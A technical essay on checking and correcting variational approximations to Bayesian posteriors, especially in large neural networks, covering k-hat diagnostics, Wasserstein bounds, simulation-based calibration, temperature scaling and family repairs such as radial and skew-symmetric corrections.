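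Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest weights and report its shape parameter, k̂. A larger k̂ means a heavier tail, and above ½ the weights have infinite variance. They accept a fit when k̂ is below 0.7. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives a stricter limit for small samples, 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) for S draws, which is 0.5 for 100 draws and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200. The limit reflects how many draws reliable reweighting needs. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* that this number grows like exp(k/(1 − k)²), a formula that gives about 7 at k = 0.5, 2,400 at 0.7 and 10^39 at 0.9.

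The k̂ diagnostic can show that an optimiser stopped too early. In a regression with 100 coefficients, Yao and colleagues got a k̂ of 4.4 with a loose stopping rule and 0.61 with a strict one. For the eight-schools model, k̂ was lower for the non-centred version (0.64), which is the better one, than for the centred version (1.00). For a cancer classifier with 7,129 gene features, k̂ was 9.8. That fit took minutes, compared with hours for MCMC, but it missed a second peak in some parameters.

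A peak that no draw from q reaches can go undetected. Yao and colleagues give the example of a target with 80% of its mass in a narrow peak at 0 and 20% in another at 3. A Gaussian that matches the first peak gives every draw the same importance weight, so k̂ indicates a perfect fit.

A low k̂ also shows only that reweighting will work, not that the fit is accurate. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) fitted a factorised approximation, which cannot represent correlation, to two strongly correlated regression coefficients. They minimised a divergence that favours wide fits and got a k̂ of 0.34, but the fit's covariance error was 0.72, on a scale where the posterior's own spread is 0.93. Reweighting cut the error to 0.11.

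Conversely, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) notes that a large k̂ does not necessarily make an approximation useless. In an astronomy application, *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) found no apparent relation between k̂ and the errors in estimated distances.

Dhaka and colleagues recommend almost always reweighting, even when k̂ is large, but their own predictive scores give limited support for this. Across six real data sets, reweighting a reverse-KL fit lowered the held-out log-likelihood on four and raised it on two. In the worst case, it fell from −2,512 to −5,418, while HMC scored −1,681 on the same data.

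### Why importance weights fail at a million parameters

Suppose the exact posterior makes a million weights independent Gaussians. Let q have exactly the right means, but make each variance 10% too small. The reverse KL for one weight is

½(0.9 − 1 − log 0.9) ≈ 0.0027 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For all the weights together it is about 2,700 nats. Yet a 95% interval for any one weight still contains 93.7% of the posterior's mass, and the standard deviation of any output that is linear in the weights is only 5% too small. Few users would notice.

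The importance weights, however, are useless, because one draw dominates any sample of practical size. Each draw's log weight is a sum of a million small terms and has a standard deviation of 71, so the weights of two typical draws differ by a factor of around 10^29. Reliable reweighting needs roughly exp(KL(p||q)) draws, which here is e^2,875, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The standard deviation of the log weights would fall to 1 only if every variance were right to within about 0.14%.

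In this example, a k̂ computed from a few thousand draws would be in the tens, even though the exact tail shape k is only 0.1, which would normally count as excellent. The weights' light tail starts far beyond anything a real sample reaches. Making the variances 10% too large puts an upper limit on the weights, but this doesn't help because the limit is about e^47,655 times the ideal weight. Dhaka and colleagues saw the same effect on correlated Gaussians with up to 50 dimensions. Their real examples had at most 90 parameters, and they did not test neural networks.

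Variational fits can fail the k̂ check with far fewer than a million parameters. In *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026), none of the standard ELBO fits to 50 simulated data sets with 5,000 candidate predictors had a k̂ of 0.7 or below. Fits adapted to importance sampling met that threshold in 50% to 68% of cases.

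A high k̂ for a large network is therefore very little help in judging whether the predictions are usable. Computing k̂ for one weight at a time does not solve this problem, because it would require the exact posterior density of that weight alone, which is unknown. Yao and colleagues also found that such values could be tiny even when the fit was poor.

### Wasserstein bounds

A small KL divergence does not guarantee accurate variances. Huggins and colleagues fit a Gaussian to a Student-t with barely more than 2 degrees of freedom and show that the variance can be wrong by any factor while the divergence stays below 0.12. They therefore bound the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ε, the fitted mean and each fitted standard deviation are within ε of their true values.

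Their bound multiplies a moment of q, which supplies the units, by

(exp(D₂) − 1)^(1/4),

where exp(D₂) is the average squared importance weight once the weights average 1. They estimate an upper limit for D₂ from the ELBO and a matching upper bound on log p(D). For the non-centred eight-schools model, the Wasserstein bound was 15, while the fitted mean was off by only 0.14. For a full-covariance fit to the two regression coefficients, the bound was 0.39 and the error about 0.01. These bounds are safe but loose, by factors of about 100 and 40.

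With a million weights, the bound becomes extremely loose. In the example above, the exact Wasserstein distance is 51, about 5% of a draw's typical distance from the centre. But D₂ is about 6,200, so the bound has more than 600 digits.

The estimated bound can also be too small, because it is computed from draws of q. For the target with peaks at 0 and 3, the draws have equal weights, so the estimated D₂ and the bound are both zero, although the fitted mean is 0 and the true mean is 0.6. Huggins and colleagues advise against trusting the bound when k̂ exceeds 0.7, but k̂ would not exceed 0.7 here. They tested the method on models with ten and two parameters.

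### Simulation-based calibration

In simulation-based calibration, the analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates a data set from them, fits q to the simulated data, and records the rank of each original parameter among draws from q. If inference is exact, these ranks are uniformly distributed over many repetitions. Ranks that pile up at both ends mean q is too narrow, and lopsided ranks mean its centre is biased. For the factorised fit to two weights with correlation 0.9, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true weight in only 61% of simulations. The check can therefore measure errors of scale directly, but only averaged over data sets.

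Yao and colleagues use a weaker version that tests only whether the ranks are symmetric. Their proof that symmetric ranks indicate an unbiased mean assumes that the posterior and q are both symmetric. In the gene model, one coefficient passed the test even though its fitted distribution on the real data was a spike at zero. The prior was symmetric, so errors in opposite directions cancelled across the simulated data sets.

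This check needs two changes for neural networks. The ranks should be computed for the network's outputs rather than its individual weights, because q usually settles on one copy of a solution and the network that generated the simulated data may be another copy. The simulated data should also look like real data, which is doubtful under the usual prior, since Wenzel and colleagues found that networks drawn from it put nearly every picture in the same few classes.

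*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) deals with the second problem by conditioning on the observed data. The method draws parameters from the fitted posterior, simulates a new data set from each draw, and refits the model to the real and simulated data together (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025). The draws should again have uniform ranks.

This version can understate the error, because the draws come from the same faulty fit. In the two-weight example, if each simulated data set is as informative as the real one, the new fit reports a variance of 0.19/2 for each weight, in units of the original posterior variance, but the draws scatter around its centre with variance (0.19 + 1)/4. The fit therefore appears to give 32% of the right variance instead of the true 19%, and its 95% intervals appear to have 73% coverage instead of the true 61%.

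Both versions require a refit for every simulation. Samplawski and colleagues report 5 to 20 minutes per run for adapters, and at that rate 200 refits would take 17 to 67 hours on one GPU.

### A reflection test without a reference

The published asymmetry scores use the true mean and draws from a reference sampler. Margossian and colleagues suggest developing a symmetry check for everyday use but do not provide one. An obvious candidate takes draws w from q, reflects them through the fitted mean ν, and computes

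Δ(w) = log p(D, w) − log p(D, 2ν − w).

The unknown p(D) cancels. Large values mean that the posterior is lopsided around ν, so the theorems on the mean don't apply.

Small values of Δ are weaker evidence, because a fit to one of two distant, symmetric peaks passes this test, and so does a fit with the right centre and the wrong scale. False alarms are also likely in high dimensions. If a million independent weights each have a skewness of 0.01, a Gaussian reverse-KL fit has almost exactly the right mean, but Δ has a standard deviation of about 8, so the densities at opposite points often differ by a factor of several hundred. A usable test for networks would probably have to reflect points along only a few chosen directions at a time.

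### Coverage on held-out data

A bad approximation can still predict well. Yao and colleagues fitted factorised Gaussians to logistic regressions with increasingly correlated inputs. As the correlation rose, the approximation got worse, but the held-out log-likelihood improved because the prediction task became easier.

Average coverage can also hide errors. In the earlier example with 100 weights and one observation, the fitted output variance is 91 times too large at the observed input and 11 times too small in unobserved directions. If nine tenths of the held-out inputs match the observed one and the rest lie in unobserved directions, nominal 95% intervals cover virtually all outcomes in the first group and 45% in the second. The overall coverage is 94.5%, very close to the nominal 95%.

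### What one fitted temperature can repair

The simplest repair is to multiply the fitted covariance by a number T, chosen on held-out data. This leaves the mean and correlations unchanged. Under elliptical symmetry, a full-covariance fit has already recovered both and lacks only the common factor γ², so a single number is enough to correct it.

Even then, T corrects the covariance but not the shape of the tails. A Gaussian fit to a high-dimensional Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom needs a different T for each purpose.

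| What should be right | T |
| --- | --- |
| 50% interval | 1.29 |
| 95% interval | 2.64 |
| Variance | 3 |
| 99% interval | 5.14 |

Held-out data may also contain little information about T. If uncertainty about the weights makes up 1% of the predictive variance and noise makes up the rest, doubling T raises the total by only 1%. It would take about 20,000 held-out outcomes just to reduce the sampling error of the variance to that size. And if the assumed noise level is wrong, the fitted T compensates for that too, so it no longer estimates the missing factor.

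In the 100-weight example, no single T works for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With the same mix of held-out inputs as before, maximum likelihood gives T = 1.11, although the unobserved directions need T = 11. An analyst would conclude that the fit needed almost no correction. Checking familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately would expose the problem, if the held-out data include both.

### Repairs to the variational family

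Ghafourpour, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Variational inference via radial transport*, replace the single factor with a radial profile. Their method, radVI, starts from a Gaussian fit and changes coordinates so that the Gaussian's contours become spheres. It then moves each Gaussian draw along its ray from the centre. The new distance is an increasing function of the old one, learned by minimising the reverse KL. At the optimum, the log density at radius r is the average of the log target over the sphere of that radius, up to a constant.

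If the target is elliptical, the recovery theorems imply that the Gaussian fit has the right centre and contours. Replacing the Gaussian's radial profile with the best-fitting one then reproduces the target exactly, including its variances, and requires no held-out data. Linear response, by comparison, does not correct the factor γ².

On a 50-dimensional Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom, the squared Wasserstein distance to the target was 25.9 for a Laplace approximation, 2.0 for Gaussian variational inference and 0.12 for radVI. The method also helped on a funnel with 25 effects, which is not elliptical. The true variance of the funnel's scale parameter is 4, and the estimate rose from 0.27 with the Gaussian fit to 2.41 with radVI. (The exact Gaussian optimum is about 0.08, so the Gaussian baseline had probably not converged.)

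Ghafourpour and colleagues prove convergence only for strongly log-concave targets, which excludes the Student-t. Their experiments used only synthetic distributions, with up to about 100 parameters. A radial profile also treats all directions alike, so it cannot repair the 100-weight fit.

Skewness needs a different correction. Pozza, Durante and Szabo (2024), in *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions*, draw w from a symmetric fit and keep it with probability

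p(D, w) / [ p(D, w) + p(D, 2ν − w) ].

The correction keeps a draw w from the original fit with a probability that depends only on Δ(w), and otherwise replaces it with its reflection, 2ν − w. The reflection test therefore needs no extra computation once the correction has been made. The corrected distribution is provably never further from the posterior than the original fit, in either KL divergence or in total variation. For a Laplace approximation with a fixed number of parameters, the error falls roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n. On a real data set with 30,524 observations and a model with 62 parameters, drawing 10,000 corrected samples took 8 seconds, compared with about an hour for HMC.

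The correction cannot repair the scale. Reflecting a draw does not change its distance from ν, so the average squared distance stays the same. The correction also becomes less effective in high dimensions, because each draw is either reflected or not, which cannot adjust every coordinate separately. In a Laplace fit to the million weights with skewness 0.01, the mean of each weight is off by 0.005 standard deviations, and the correction removes only about an eighth of that error.

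Symmetrised families deal with equivalent copies of a solution. Gelberg and colleagues tried them on networks with up to 30 hidden units, or about 24,000 weights, and gained little. A mixture of several fits can instead cover solutions that make different predictions, but adding components that don't overlap raises the ELBO by at most the log of their number, which is 3.9 nats for 50 components. The harmless error in the million-weight example lowers it by 2,700 nats. Predictions are therefore a better guide than the ELBO to a mixture's value. The closest large-scale evidence is Izmailov and colleagues' ensemble of 50 ResNet-20 networks. It was not a variational mixture, but it matched HMC better than factorised variational inference did.

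The last option is to approximate the distribution of a network's outputs at chosen inputs instead of the distribution of its weights. All permuted copies of a network have the same outputs, so the permutation problem disappears. Much of the problem of scale disappears too. In the million-weight example, the KL divergence for 100 independent linear outputs is 0.27 nats, and the log importance weights have a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 71. However, the posterior density of a set of outputs is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the weights that produce them.

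Gaussian processes avoid this integral by defining a distribution over functions directly. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, using one to select useful training examples worked where the factorised fit failed, but with only 55 labelled examples. The computation needed for exact inference grows with the cube of the number of examples. Among methods for language models, Laplace-LoRA comes closest to this approach because it samples logits directly, although its Gaussian over the logits still comes from an approximation over the adapter weights. Samplawski and colleagues ran it on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

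### What a report of Bayesian uncertainty should state

A reader can judge a claim about uncertainty only if its authors give enough detail to separate the posterior's effect on the predictions from other effects.

- They should say which parameters are random and which are frozen, since the posterior omits uncertainty about the frozen ones.
- They should give the prior and every number that sets the spread, such as the weight on the KL term or a fitted temperature, along with the data they used to choose it.
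- They should name the variational family and the divergence, and show how much the predictions change when training starts from different points.
- If they compared the fit with a long sampler run, even on a smaller version of the problem, they should report how closely the predictions agreed. If they made no such comparison, good calibration does not entitle them to call the posterior accurate.
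- They should report calibration or coverage separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with the number of examples in each group. The same table should include temperature scaling and a single network at the mean weights, because these simple baselines often account for most of the gain.
- They should publish the checks that failed. A k̂ of 30 on a large network may be harmless, but readers need to know that nobody can correct the fit by reweighting it.
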